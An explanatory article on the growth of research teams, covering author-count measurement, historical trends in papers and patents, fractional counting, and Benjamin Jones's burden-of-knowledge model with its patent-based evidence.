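# Team size and productivity in science and invention

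## What is a research team, and how much have teams grown?

A research team is a group of people who work together on one scientific project or invention and share the credit for it. Teams range from pairs, often a doctoral student and a supervisor, to particle physics collaborations with several thousand members. In 1900 scientists in almost every field usually published alone. By 2020 the average paper in the natural sciences had at least four authors. Invention has also shifted toward teams, and more than three quarters of new US patents now name at least two people.

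Teams are a central subject of the science of science, the study of research itself, mostly through large databases of papers, patents and citations. Researchers in this field broadly agree that teams have grown, but they disagree about why, about whether each member of a large team produces more or less than a person working alone, and about whether large teams make different kinds of discoveries from small ones. More recently, some researchers have begun asking similar questions about teams of AI agents, which are AI models that work on a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to results. Nearly all of the large-scale evidence on human teams comes from counting the names on papers and patents, so this section first covers how that counting works.

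### Reading a team off a list of names

In nearly all of this literature, "team size" means the number of authors on a paper or inventors on a patent, because the big databases list those names but don't record who actually did the work. These counts are easy to obtain and go back more than a century, but they can overstate or understate the number of people who contributed.

Some people listed as authors did very little. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) describes two common forms of honorary or "gift" authorship: colleagues add a senior person who contributed too little to deserve it, or junior researchers share authorship among themselves to help their careers. Author lists can also leave out people who contributed a good deal. According to *Research coauthorship 1900–2020* (Thelwall and Maflahi, 2022), a contributor may get only an acknowledgement,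 or no formal recognition, and the rules for authorship differ. One widely used scheme lists 14 kinds of contribution, including software, data curation and supervision, any of which might justify authorship if it is substantial enough. Stricter guidelines require every author to have helped write the article. Under those guidelines, a technician who ran the instruments for a year but did no writing could only be acknowledged, though the looser scheme could make them an author.

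Author lists can also undercount the laboratory behind a paper. A biologist may belong to a group of twenty and publish with four of its members. Five authors is about right for the project but far too low for the group whose equipment, money and advice the project used. In particle physics, author lists tend to overcount, because whole collaborations sign their papers, including members who did not work on the particular analysis.

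Databases can also distort author counts. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs the PubMed index of biomedical papers, recorded at most ten authors per paper from late 1983 and at most 25 from 1996, and dropped the limit only in 2000, according to NLM's *Number of Authors per MEDLINE®/PubMed® Citation*. A "single author" can even be an institution. In *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, Alsudais (2026) studied arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals review them, and found that collaborations accounted for between 1.3% and 2.7% of each year's apparently solo papers, a share small enough to ignore for most purposes.

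### Three quantities that move separately

Arguments about team size often slide between three different numbers:

- **People per project** is team size in the sense above.
- **Output per person** is the number of papers or patents that a group of people produces in a given time, divided by the number of people in the group.
- **Researchers in parallel** is the number of people active in a whole field at once, across all of its projects.

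A rise in team size does not by itself show how the number of researchers in a field or their output per person has changed. In a field of 1,000 researchers who work in pairs, with each pair finishing one paper a year, total output is 500 papers a year, or half a paper per person. If the field doubles to 2,000 people who still work in pairs at the same pace, team size and output per person stay the same. If the original 1,000 instead regroup into teams of ten that each finish five papers a year, team size grows fivefold, but the number of researchers and their output per person stay the same.

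Output per person needs one more convention, because a joint paper appears on several people's publication lists. Fractional counting divides the credit for one paper or patent among its authors, so that each author of a five-author paper gets one fifth. Official statisticians use it too. Under the method in NCSES's *Technical Appendix*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a county that is home to two of a patent's five inventors receives two fifths of a patent. Four researchers are enough to show what the convention does:

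| What four researchers do in one year | Papers in total | Papers on each person's list | Fractional papers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each writes one paper alone | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All four co-write six papers | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| All four co-write three papers | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

In the six-paper case, the four have become half again as productive, but counting the papers on each person's publication list would make the increase look sixfold. In the three-paper case, their lists have tripled even though they have become less productive. In general, the average number of papers on a person's list equals average team size multiplied by average fractional output, so a growing team lengthens everyone's list even when the group produces no more papers than before.

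In astronomy, the number of papers published per author has fallen, while the number that carry the average astronomer's name has risen. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) covers 1850 to 2025. The average number of authors per paper stayed close to one until about 1960 and reached about ten in 2025. Papers published per active author fell from more than two a year in the 19th century to 0.3. With ten authors per paper, that puts the average astronomer's name on about three papers a year, more than in the 19th century. The fall to 0.3 may overstate the decline in output, because papers have been getting longer and now average about 12 pages. Pages per author have fallen only by half since their peak in 1977, from about eight to four.

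### Price's forecast

In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made the first famous projection of how authorship would grow, using papers listed in *Chemical Abstracts* up to 1960. *Multiple Authorship in Biochemistry and Other Fields* (Yitzhaki and Ben-Tamar, 1990) summarizes his claims. More than 80% of papers had a single author in 1900, and a quarter had three or more in 1960. If the trend held, single-author papers would disappear by 1980, and papers with three or more authors would be more than half of the total. Beyond that, Price saw science moving toward "an infinity of authors per paper".

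Others thought this was exaggerated. Clarke, who studied experimental biology, told journal planners in 1964 to expect no more than 2.3 authors per biomedical paper even in 1980. Meadows argued in 1974 that the decline of solo work would follow an S-shaped curve and flatten out, and Beaver and Rosen wrote in 1979 that collaboration was nearing its limit.

Yitzhaki and Ben-Tamar tested these forecasts on one leading periodical, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, by counting authors in every fifth year or so from 1905 to 1988. The average rose from 1.36 to 3.83 authors per paper. Papers with three or more authors went from 39% in 1970 to 53% in 1975, so Price's forecast for those came true early. Solo papers fell from about 67% in 1910 to 3.5% in 1980 but then stayed at around 4%, rather than dying out as Price had predicted. The sceptics' forecasts of the average number of authors were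 less accurate. NLM's counts for biomedicine as a whole give 2.81 authors per paper for 1980–1984, already well above Clarke's ceiling, and the biochemistry journal showed no sign of saturation, with growth speeding up after 1975. One journal is a narrow base, though, and Price's own data came from chemistry, a field where co-authorship started early.

### Nineteen million papers

Much later, Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) settled the basic fact in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, using 19.9 million papers from the Web of Science, a commercial citation database, and 2.1 million US patents. The papers began in 1955 for science and engineering, 1956 for the social sciences and 1975 for the arts and humanities; the patents also began in 1975. They counted any paper or patent with more than one name on it as the work of a team.

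In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Teams also became more common in the social sciences, where they wrote 17.5% of papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Expensive equipment, the usual explanation for the growth in science and engineering, does not fit that increase. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.7 to 2.3. In the arts and humanities, solo authors still wrote over 90% of papers, but teamwork was increasing there too. Average team size grew in 170 of 171 science and engineering subfields, all 54 social science subfields, 24 of 27 humanities subfields, and all 36 patent categories.

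This chart shows some of the fields in the supplement to Wuchty and colleagues' paper. The arrows run from the late 1950s to the late 1990s for papers in the sciences and social sciences. They start in the late 1970s for history, and run from the late 1970s to the early 1990s for patents.

| Field | Average team size | Share by teams | Team citations relative to solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.02 → 4.39 | 57% → 87% | 2.05 → 3.10 |
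| Physics | 1.72 → 4.05 | 49% → 85% | 1.05 → 1.67 |
| Computer science | 1.32 → 2.39 | 23% → 74% | 0.96 → 1.48 |
| Mathematics | 1.22 → 1.84 | 19% → 57% | 2.54 → 1.67 |
| Psychology | 1.47 → 2.57 | 33% → 72% | 0.99 → 1.99 |
| Economics | 1.10 → 1.71 | 9% → 52% | 1.37 → 1.62 |
| Political science | 1.06 → 1.23 | 5% → 17% | 4.34 → 3.54 |
| History | 1.06 → 1.08 | 5% → 7% | 2.04 → 2.28 |
| Drug and medical patents | 1.71 → 2.23 | 44% → 58% | 1.20 → 1.25 |

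The last column shows relative team impact, which is the average number of citations to team papers divided by the average number to solo papers in the same field and period. A value above 1 means that team papers get cited more. Across science and engineering, the ratio rose from 1.7 in 1955 to 2.1 in 2000. Growth in team size doesn't fully explain this rise, because the advantage also grew for teams of a fixed size. Two-author papers received 1.30 times the citations of solo papers in the 1950s and 1.74 times in the 1990s. Teams have more authors who can cite their own work, but removing self-citations lowered the ratio by only 5% to 10%.

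The change was sharpest among the most cited papers. In the 1950s, solo authors in science and the social sciences were more likely than teams to write both uncited papers and the most cited ones. By the late 1990s, teams were more likely to write the most cited papers, and a team paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Solo workers in patents and the humanities never had this advantage with highly cited work. The patent ratios are weak throughout, partly because applicants have reasons to avoid citing earlier patents and examiners add most of the citations.

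Wuchty and colleagues also tested whether teams grew simply because fields did, by regressing the logarithm of team size on the logarithm of the number of researchers in the subfield, controlling for fixed differences between subfields and between years. Doubling the size of a science or engineering field was associated with only a 2% rise in its average team size. Over the period, fields had grown by 2.6 log points (about 13-fold) and teams by 0.6 log points (about 1.8-fold). Growth in the number of researchers could therefore account for 0.02 × 2.6 / 0.6, or about 9%, of the growth in teams. Most of the rise is left to other causes, among them the pressure that accumulating knowledge puts on individuals to specialise.

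### The counts since 2000

Teams kept growing after Wuchty and colleagues' data ended. In biomedicine, NLM's average rose from 1.89 authors per paper before 1975 to 3.39 in 1990–1994, 5.19 in 2010–2014 and 6.38 in 2020–2023. The old caps on recorded names must have lowered the 1980s and 1990s figures a little, but the average did not jump when the cap ended in 2000, so the effect cannot have been large.

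Thelwall and Maflahi did the broadest study, covering 88 million journal article records from 1900 to 2020 (each article is counted once for each of its fields). The average number of authors per article rose in all 332 narrow fields they examined. By 2020 it ranged from under two in the arts and humanities to six in immunology and microbiology.

They used the geometric mean because large teams pull the ordinary average above the typical team size, even when none is as large as the biggest physics collaborations. If 99 papers have four authors each and one paper, from the ATLAS collaboration in particle physics, has 2,862, the ordinary average is about 33 authors. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and then converts back, is about 4.3. *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (James, Rodriguez and Miller, 2025) reports a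 mean of 3.78 authors but a median of 3 for some 15 million journal papers from 1970 to 2009, with a maximum of 3,176.

The median has also risen, so a few very large teams can't explain the whole increase. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) reports that the mean number of authors per paper rose from four to about eight between 1991 and 2024, and the median from three to five. The share of papers with three authors fell from 21% to 17%. Teams have also grown within individual fields and journals. Cunningham and colleagues found that computer science went from 2.6 authors per paper in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024, and The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, found that the *Journal of Neuroscience* went from 3.9 in 1996 to 6.3 in 2023.

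Papers with very long author lists are rare, but the number with more than 1,000 authors rose sharply after 2009, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in *How Many Scientists Does It Take to Write a Paper?* (Price, 2015). The longest author list in NLM's records has 5,154 names.

The newest patent figures come from PatentWorld, a data project on 9.36 million US patents by Saerom (Ronnie) Lee of the Wharton School, whose *Complete Content Guide* describes the sources and coverage. PatentWorld's *The collaborative turn and team size effects on quality* reports that the average patent had 1.7 inventors in 1976 and 3.2 in 2025, counting through September. Crouch (2024), in *The Team-Based Reality of Modern Innovation*, also gives an average of 3.2 for 2024. Patents with five or more inventors rose from 2.5% to 21% of the total. The share of patents with a single inventor fell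 from 58% to 23%, even though their number nearly doubled from about 41,000 a year to about 77,000, because the number of team patents grew faster.

Solo papers followed a similar path until very recently. On arXiv, which is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science, Alsudais found that the solo share fell every year from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024. It then rose to 11.2% in 2025 and 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 11.1% in the same quarter a year earlier, and it rose in all eight of the server's subject areas. Alsudais did not test whether AI tools caused the rise. In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) reports that the decline halted or partly reversed after late 2022 in most of 26 fields across a much larger database, and that average team size levelled off in many of them. On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers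 a month, which may lower the solo share even if the way people work doesn't change.

### How much of the rise is habit?

Some of the rise in authors per paper surely comes from people crediting authors more freely rather than working in larger groups. The question is whether this could explain most of the rise, or even all of it.

Cunningham and colleagues offer the most direct evidence, from 17 million papers published between 2000 and 2024. The number of papers per author rose until 2020, while fractional output per author, which splits credit for each paper equally among its authors, fell by about 10%. It fell faster after 2020, at least partly because of delays in the database. They argue that the internet and shared software should have made collaboration easier, so a fall in fractional output suggests that more and more listed authors are contributing little. In their example, if one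 of four authors did nothing, the other three each get credit for a quarter of a paper when they deserve a third.

The credit that the other authors lose goes to the fourth author. Average fractional output is total papers divided by total people, so gift authorship for a professor who publishes anyway changes neither total. Gift authorship lowers the average only when it goes to someone who would otherwise have had no paper that year. A technician who finally gets deserved credit lowers it in the same way, and so does a real rise in the work that each paper takes. The 10% fall is therefore compatible with a lot of gift authorship or with hardly any.

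Looser customs about who is named as an author probably don't explain all of the growth in teams. If they did, 1.6 of the 3.5 names on the average science and engineering paper in 2000, nearly half, would have to belong to people who would have been left off in 1955. That is at least imaginable in biomedicine, with its technicians and heads of department. In mathematics, about two thirds of the co-authored papers of the late 1990s would have to be papers that a mathematician of the 1950s would have signed alone. Some may have gained a second name because supervisors who were once only thanked are now listed, but this is unlikely to account for two thirds of them. Wuchty and colleagues also note that teams grew across fields whose customs differ widely on the order of names, the use of postdoctoral researchers and grant funding. Standards would have had to loosen in nearly all of these fields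 at once.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 1998 study that already found gift authorship common in medical journals, and the practice can add to the upward trend in team size only if it has become more common. Authorship habits probably account for less than half of the long rise, and for a larger part in medicine than in mathematics, but this evidence doesn't establish the exact fraction. In comparisons over a few decades within one field, a difference of half an author is probably too small to support strong conclusions.

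### Citations per paper and output per person

The citation advantage of teams is measured per paper, and a team paper involves more researchers. The advantage therefore cannot show that teamwork makes researchers more productive, though it is often taken as proof.

Two-author papers in the 1990s received 1.74 times as many citations as solo papers. Divided between the two authors, that is 0.87 times a solo paper's citations each, up from 0.65 in the 1950s. Science and engineering teams in general received 2.1 times as many citations as solo authors, but they averaged at least 3.5 people, so each member's share was at most 0.6 times a solo author's.

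That does not prove teams are less productive either, since people on a joint paper may each have spent less time on it. Suppose a solo researcher finishes one paper a year and it gets 10 citations. A pair that also finishes one paper a year gets 17.4 citations, or 8.7 each, which is less than each would get alone. A pair that finishes three such papers every two years gets 26.1 citations a year, or about 13 each, which is more. The ratio of citations per paper is 1.74 in both cases, so telling them apart requires following people over time to see how many papers each completes in a year.

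Able researchers with interesting projects and good funding also attract collaborators, and their papers might have done well with fewer authors. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) finds that Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for other papers matched by field and decade. This is good evidence that large teams produce much celebrated work, but it does not show what the same six or seven people would have produced in groups of two or three. Someone deciding how to organise researchers would need that comparison.

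## Why would growing knowledge push researchers into teams?

A team of six cannot always split into three pairs, because each pair may know too little to finish the work. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University and one of Wuchty's co-authors, built a theory of team growth around this problem, which he calls the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has to learn more, or specialise more narrowly, before contributing. Jones developed the theory over three versions of *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*: a draft, Jones (2004); a working paper, Jones (2005); and the published article, Jones (2009).

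Jones's motivating case is the microprocessor, which took four people to invent. Ted Hoff of Intel had the original idea and worked out the architecture with Stan Mazor and Masatoshi Shima. But Hoff and Mazor did not know how to turn the architecture into a working chip, and the project began to lag. According to the history Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world knew how to do the next step, an engineer named Federico Faggin.

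Simple arithmetic suggests that such cases should become more common. In *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, Jones (2010) counts 941,000 journal articles published in 2006, after average growth of 5.5% a year. Someone who read one of those articles every day that year would have read about one in 2,600. If people can absorb only a fixed number of articles, the share any one person knows halves about every 13 years at that growth rate.

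This surely exaggerates the problem, since many papers repeat or replace earlier ones and no inventor needs to know them all. It also assumes that people don't adjust, when they can study for longer or master a smaller area. The formal model is about how they choose between the two.

### The innovator's choice

In the 2005 version of the model, everyone starts adult life knowing nothing useful for invention and chooses a career. Production workers need no education and earn a wage. Innovators pay for an education at the start, then occasionally have ideas and earn money by licensing them.

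Jones pictures knowledge as a circle, with electronics along one stretch, biochemistry along another and economics along a third. An innovator picks a starting point and masters a stretch of the circle from there. The length of that stretch, as a fraction of the circle, is the innovator's breadth, *b*. Every point on the circle has a depth, *D*, which is how much an innovator must learn there to reach the frontier. The amount an innovator learns is therefore *b* × *D*. Innovators can choose their breadth but not their depth, because in this model someone who stops short of the frontier cannot invent anything.

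| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The economy's productivity, which stands for its level of technology |
| D | Depth of knowledge, with D = X^δ |
| b | Breadth of one person's expertise |
| E | Cost of education, with E = (b × D)^ε |
| δ | How strongly depth grows as technology advances |
| ε | How steeply the cost of education rises with the amount learned |
| β | How strongly breadth raises an innovator's productivity |
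| σ | How strongly crowding in a specialty lowers it |
| χ | How strongly advancing technology raises it (or lowers it, if negative) |
| k | Breadth of expertise that an idea requires |

The Greek letters are all exponents. If ε is 2, learning twice as much takes four times as long. If δ is 0.5, depth doubles when productivity quadruples. Jones also allows δ to be negative, because new ideas sometimes simplify old ones or make them obsolete.

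Ideas come at random, and each needs expertise across a random breadth *k*. A statistician may be able to develop a new method alone, but an engineer who thinks of a new space shuttle will need help from people in many other specialties. Innovators work alone when *k* is no greater than *b*, the breadth of their own expertise. Otherwise they recruit the fewest partners who can cover the rest, so the minimum team size is *k*/*b*, rounded up to a whole number.

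An innovator's expected income at any moment is

X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β × M

where *L* is the number of innovators in the same specialty and *M* is the size of the market for an invention while its patent lasts. Breadth raises income because someone who knows more facts, theories and methods has more to combine into new ideas. Crowding lowers it because people in the same specialty partly duplicate each other's work.

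For a given specialty, breadth is the only part of this formula that the innovator controls. Everything else, added up over an expected career, can go into a single number *A*. The innovator then chooses *b* to make the following as large as possible:

lifetime payoff = A × b^β − (b × D)^ε

The first term is lifetime income and the second is the cost of education. The best choice is the breadth at which a little more would add exactly as much to the cost as to the income. Setting the derivative to zero gives

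β × lifetime income = ε × cost of education

so education always takes the same share of lifetime income, β/ε. With β at 0.5 and ε at 2, for example, that share is a quarter, however deep the field and however rich the economy. (The ratio of education to what remains after paying for it is β/(ε − β), which the 2005 appendix prints upside down.) The result requires ε to be larger than β. Otherwise learning is so cheap relative to its rewards that everyone masters the whole circle, and nobody needs a partner.

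### What happens when everyone chooses

In equilibrium, nobody can gain by choosing differently. Innovators avoid crowded specialties, so they spread evenly around the circle, and any partner an idea needs exists. People also move between invention and production until the two careers offer the same lifetime payoff. Innovators of the same generation thus earn equal incomes, spend equal amounts on education and choose the same breadth.

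From here Jones derives three predictions about change over time:

1. Each generation of innovators gets more education than the one before.
2. Innovators become more specialised, but only if depth grows fast enough.
3. Teams get larger, under the same condition.

The first prediction, that education grows over time, follows from rising incomes in Jones's equilibrium. A larger market makes inventions more valuable, so more education is worth paying for, and spending on education keeps pace with income. This happens even if the depth of knowledge stays the same or falls. Longer doctorates are therefore not by themselves evidence of a growing burden of knowledge, although people often cite them that way. Most people would say that students train longer because there is more to learn, and *Modeling Creativity and Technological Leadership*, a set of lecture slides by Acemoglu (2016), sketches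 the theory in roughly that way. In the slides' account, technologies get deeper and people take longer to master them, until nobody can master them all and people specialise and form teams.

The condition in the second prediction comes from comparing two growth rates. Spending on education rises in line with productivity, so the amount a person learns grows as X^(1/ε), while depth grows as X^δ. Breadth is the amount learned divided by depth, so it shrinks only if δ is greater than 1/ε, that is, if knowledge accumulates too fast for people's growing investment in education to keep up.

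### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 units of knowledge around the circle and an innovator can learn 40 of them, a breadth of 0.4. A few generations later, the knowledge behind every invention has doubled, so the circle holds 200 units. Innovators now learn 60 units, 50% more than before, but their breadth falls from 0.4 to 60/200, or 0.3.

| | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
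| Knowledge around the circle | 100 units | 200 units |
| Amount one person learns | 40 units | 60 units |
| Breadth of one person | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Minimum team for an idea that spans 35% of the circle | 1 | 2 |
| Minimum team for an idea that spans 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum team for an idea that spans 80% | 2 | 3 |
| Average team, if all spans are equally likely | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The later innovators know more than their predecessors, but they can carry out only 30% of their ideas alone, down from 40%. Team size changes by whole people, so some ideas don't need a larger team than before. An idea that spans half the circle still needs two people, because the earlier pair together knew more than the idea required.

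Whether history follows the second column depends on how hard learning becomes. If ε is 2, learning 50% more costs 2.25 times as much, so incomes must have risen 2.25-fold to pay for it. For depth to double meanwhile, δ has to be about 0.85, well above the threshold of 0.5. If δ is only 0.4, the circle grows to about 138 units, people still learn 60 of them, and breadth rises to 0.43. The average team then shrinks slightly, from 1.8 to 1.7, even though there is over a third more to know.

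The threshold depends on ε. If there is a nearly fixed limit on how much people can learn, ε is very large, so 1/ε is close to zero and almost any growth in depth makes them specialise. The arithmetic about journal articles is based on such a limit. If learning gets easier the more a person already knows, so that ε is below 1, depth would have to grow faster than productivity before anyone specialised.

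Nobody observes δ or ε directly, so Jones reasons from innovators' behaviour. If innovators are getting more education and also becoming narrower, then depth must be rising, because with constant depth the extra education would have made them broader. The two trends together are stronger evidence than either alone. But the argument assumes that education has not become less efficient, since students who spent extra years on coursework of no use to their research would produce the same pattern.

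The argument that specialisation leads to teams assumes that people's ideas stay equally broad as their expertise narrows. Jones relaxes this assumption in an appendix by letting the typical breadth of an innovator's ideas ("reach") shrink along with the breadth of their expertise ("grasp"). In his simple case, teams still grow as long as reach shrinks more slowly than grasp. If the two shrink at the same rate, team size stays the same and everyone works on smaller questions. It seems plausible that reach shrinks somewhat, since people tend to have ideas about things they understand.

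### Differences between fields

The other three predictions compare fields at one moment. Jones replaces the single circle with several, each with its own depth and its own supply of good opportunities, and lets people choose between them. In deeper fields, the model predicts:

1. Innovators are more specialised.
2. Teams are larger.
3. Innovators have no more education than those in shallower fields.

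The last of these is counterintuitive, and it depends on people being free to choose their field. Suppose that designing drugs requires much deeper knowledge than designing furniture, and that at first equal numbers of people enter each field. The drug designers would either spend more on their education or know less of their field, and either way they would be worse off. So fewer people go into drug design. Those who do face less competition and duplicate less of each other's work, so each earns more. The shift continues until the two fields offer the same lifetime payoff. In the special case where β equals σ and opportunities are equally good, a field that is twice as deep ends up with half as many innovators.

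Spending on education is a fixed share of income, so once payoffs are equal, that spending is equal too. Everyone in a generation therefore learns the same amount, and people in deeper fields cover a smaller share of their field and work in larger teams, but don't study for more years. For example, if everyone learns 40 units and all spans are equally likely, each person in a field with 100 units to know covers 0.4 of the circle, and the average team has 1.8 members. In a field with 200 units, each person covers 0.2 of the circle, and the average team has 3 members.

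Education does grow over time, however, because later generations are richer. In the worked example, the amount learned rose from 40 to 60 units, which offset part of the increase in depth. Two fields of the same era have no such difference in income, so in this model the deeper field always has narrower experts, whatever the values of δ and ε. Whether experts become narrower over time depends on both values.

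Equal education across fields depends on strong assumptions. Every field must have the same β and ε. If breadth were worth more in medicine than in software, people in medicine would spend a larger share of their income on education and study for longer. People must also be free to enter any field. A profession that limits its numbers could keep its members' incomes, and perhaps their education, above everyone else's.

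The less formal version of the theory, in which people study longer because there is more to learn, would most naturally predict longer training in deeper fields. In the published article, a page of which Acemoglu reproduces, Jones calls the similarity in ages at first invention across fields surprising and says it points to "a more nuanced mechanism". The article also presents all six patterns as facts before introducing the model to explain them. The patterns are therefore not quite predictions the theory made in advance, which matters when weighing how well the theory fits the data.

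### What it implies for growth

Each innovator adds something to the economy's productivity, so the pace of progress depends on how many innovators there are and how productive each one is. In the long run, the model's growth rate settles at

g = (1 − σ) × n / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

where *g* is the yearly growth of productivity and *n* is the growth of population. The formula holds only while the bottom line is positive.

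The top line describes researchers working in parallel. Growth economists often write 1 − σ as λ, the parallelization exponent, which is the exponent on the number of simultaneous researchers. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only about 41%, because they duplicate some of each other's work. This loss comes from the number of people in a field and would occur even if they all worked alone.

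The burden of knowledge enters through the last term, β(δ − 1/ε). The comparison in brackets also decides whether people specialise, and β sets how much specialisation reduces productivity. Suppose, for illustration, that σ, χ and β are all 0.5, ε is 2 and population grows by 1% a year. If breadth stays constant, productivity also grows by 1% a year. With δ at 0.85, as in the worked example, growth falls to about 0.74%. After a century, productivity is then about 2.1 times its starting level, rather than 2.7 times with constant breadth. With δ at 0.4, people become less specialised, and growth rises to about 1.1%.

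If population stops growing, *n* is zero and so is long-run growth. Steady progress in this model requires ever more innovators, because each one's contribution shrinks relative to the size of the economy. Jones uses this to explain why productivity growth did not speed up over the 20th century even though research expanded enormously. The rival "fishing out" theory, in which people find the easy ideas first, gives the same result through a low or negative χ. Researchers cannot distinguish the two theories using data on total research effort and productivity growth, so they need the predictions about individual inventors.

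Team size does not appear in the model's growth formula. People in the model find partners instantly and at no cost, and the partners help for free because the person with the idea has all the bargaining power. Large teams result from narrow expertise, which makes people less productive by giving them less knowledge to draw on. Breaking up the teams would only leave more ideas unfinished. So the model doesn't support the argument that larger teams waste their members' time.

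Real teams have coordination costs, the time and errors involved in dividing work and combining the results. Jones notes that if assembling a team were costly, innovators would be unwilling to form large ones, and narrow experts would abandon more of their broad ideas. Coordination costs would therefore make teams smaller than the model predicts and specialisation more damaging. Team growth in a field could level off because researchers were giving up on projects that needed too many people, even if the burden of knowledge had not eased.

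Larger teams should put each inventor's name on more patents, just as they lengthen publication lists. If teams grow but inventors patent no more often than before, Jones points out, each person must be having fewer ideas. Narrower expertise, as in the model, could cause that, but so could fishing out, where the easier ideas have already been found.

An extended version of the model includes the time education takes as well as the money. In this version, years of study rise with the logarithm of the amount learned. If the logarithm were multiplied by five years, learning 50% more would add about two years of study. Growth is then lower even when specialisation stays constant, because innovators have fewer years left to invent.

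### Ways out

The depth of knowledge researchers need does not have to keep rising, because a scientific revolution can replace a large body of difficult knowledge with something simpler. Jones gives quantum mechanics as an example. During the revolution in physics between 1900 and 1927, future Nobel laureates in physics finished their doctorates and did their prize-winning work at increasingly young ages. Both ages reached their lowest point in the late 1920s and then rose again, while in other fields they rose throughout.

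This is good evidence that the amount a field requires people to know can fall, but it fits the informal theory better than the formal one. In the formal model's equilibrium, physicists would have used their lighter burden to become broader while studying for as long as others of their generation, but they started younger instead. Perhaps people don't adjust their breadth or move between fields as readily as the model assumes, at least during an upheaval lasting only a couple of decades. If so, the prediction of equal education across fields is less secure than the predictions about specialisation and teams, which depend only on people being unable to learn everything.

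New knowledge might also become useful enough to make up for the effort of acquiring it. If χ in the formula were large enough, a constant number of researchers could sustain growth, though Jones sees little sign of this in the 20th century, when research effort rose rapidly and productivity growth stayed flat. Better teaching would also help, since people could learn more with the same effort. Jones expects human physiology to limit these gains, but that limit may not apply to AI workers in the same way.

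## Does the burden-of-knowledge account fit the evidence better than its rivals?

Growth in team size can't confirm the theory on its own, because cheaper phone calls or more expensive microscopes would also make teams grow. It is more useful to look at how old individual researchers are when they start, how widely their work ranges, and how both differ between fields. Jones did this using 2.1 million US patents granted from 1975 to 1999, which name their inventors and cite earlier patents.

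### Later starts and narrower inventors

Patents don't give inventors' ages, so Jones ran names and postcodes through a public-records website and found birth dates for about 56,000 people. He took a person's first patent as a rough marker of the end of their education. Older people may have patented before the records begin, so he kept only those who first appeared in 1985 or later, aged 25 to 35. Among the remaining 6,541 people, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The increase appeared in 29 of 36 technical fields but was statistically significant in only 12. People who first appeared after 35 showed no such trend.

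The sample covers 7.5% of US inventors and leans toward people who worked independently at some point, because patents give an inventor's postcode only when the inventor has not yet signed over the rights to someone else, usually an employer. These inventors' other patents went to companies about as often as anyone else's, which is some reassurance.

Jones measured specialisation by checking how often inventors switched technical fields from one patent to the next, using a classification of 414 fields. He included only people who patented alone, because a team's patent doesn't show which field each member knows. About 54% of these inventors switched fields between patents, and the probability of switching fell by about 6% per decade. It fell in 34 of the 36 broader fields, and the decline was significant in 20.

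The decline in field switching among solo inventors is weaker evidence of narrowing expertise than it looks. As teams became normal, the people who still worked alone may increasingly have been those whose ideas stayed close to what they already knew. Switching would then become rarer among solo inventors even if nobody's expertise had narrowed.

Team size rose in all 36 fields, but two details fit the burden-of-knowledge account poorly. US inventors' teams grew by about 17% per decade, while those of foreign inventors with US patents grew by only 8%, although both groups face the same body of knowledge. Teams also grew by about 0.4 people per decade at US organisations outside government, mostly companies, but by only 0.05 on patents whose inventors still held the rights. This second gap may exist because the ideas that need several experts have moved into companies, but it still suggests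 that how employers organise research matters too.

Inventors did not patent less often as teams grew. The time between a person's patents shortened in 19 fields and lengthened in 11, mainly because work slowed in drugs and related areas. Jones infers that the extra inventors went into larger teams, and he considers this roughly enough to explain why US patents per research worker have fallen by about half since 1975. But if inventors kept the same pace, the 32% rise in team size would lower patents per inventor by only about 24%.

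### Deeper and shallower fields

The formal model predicts that inventors in deeper fields work in larger teams and know a narrower area, but don't study for longer. Jones's averages seem to fit:

| Field | Average age at first patent | Inventors per patent | Solo inventors who switch fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 29.9 | 2.90 | 25% |
| Biotechnology | 30.5 | 2.75 | 38% |
| Organic compounds | 29.5 | 2.56 | 34% |
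| Semiconductor devices | 29.3 | 2.25 | 34% |
| Transportation | 29.0 | 1.66 | 45% |
| Furniture and house fixtures | 29.1 | 1.42 | 50% |
| Amusement devices | 29.4 | 1.41 | 37% |

The similar ages are the most surprising result, but they hardly test the model's prediction of equal education. Jones treats them as striking support, but the averages include only people who were 23 to 33 at their first patent, and this ten-year window shrinks the differences between fields. Suppose first patents come at an average age of 28 in one field and 35 in another, with a standard deviation of six years in both. Inside the window, the seven-year gap shrinks to about 1.4 years, the same as the gap between furniture and biotechnology in the table. The biotechnology figure is based on only 46 people. The window may also understate the trend toward later first patents, estimated at 0.66 years per decade.

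Jones also measured depth directly, by counting the patents that a patent cites, the patents that those cite, and so on back to 1975. Patents with a citation tree one standard deviation larger than the average for their year had about 0.15 more inventors, and those with a tree two standard deviations larger had about 0.4 more. These differences are modest, since the average patent had two inventors. The relationship grew slightly stronger when Jones controlled for the number of direct citations, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because larger teams cite more. Age at first patent differed by at most 0.1 years per standard deviation, though the same age windows reduced the measured difference.

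Solo inventors were also slightly less likely to leave a field after a patent with a large tree. Jones gives this result less weight because a large tree of recent patents may just reflect a fruitful field that people have no reason to leave. A fruitful field may also attract money and staff, so the same doubt applies to the team-size result.

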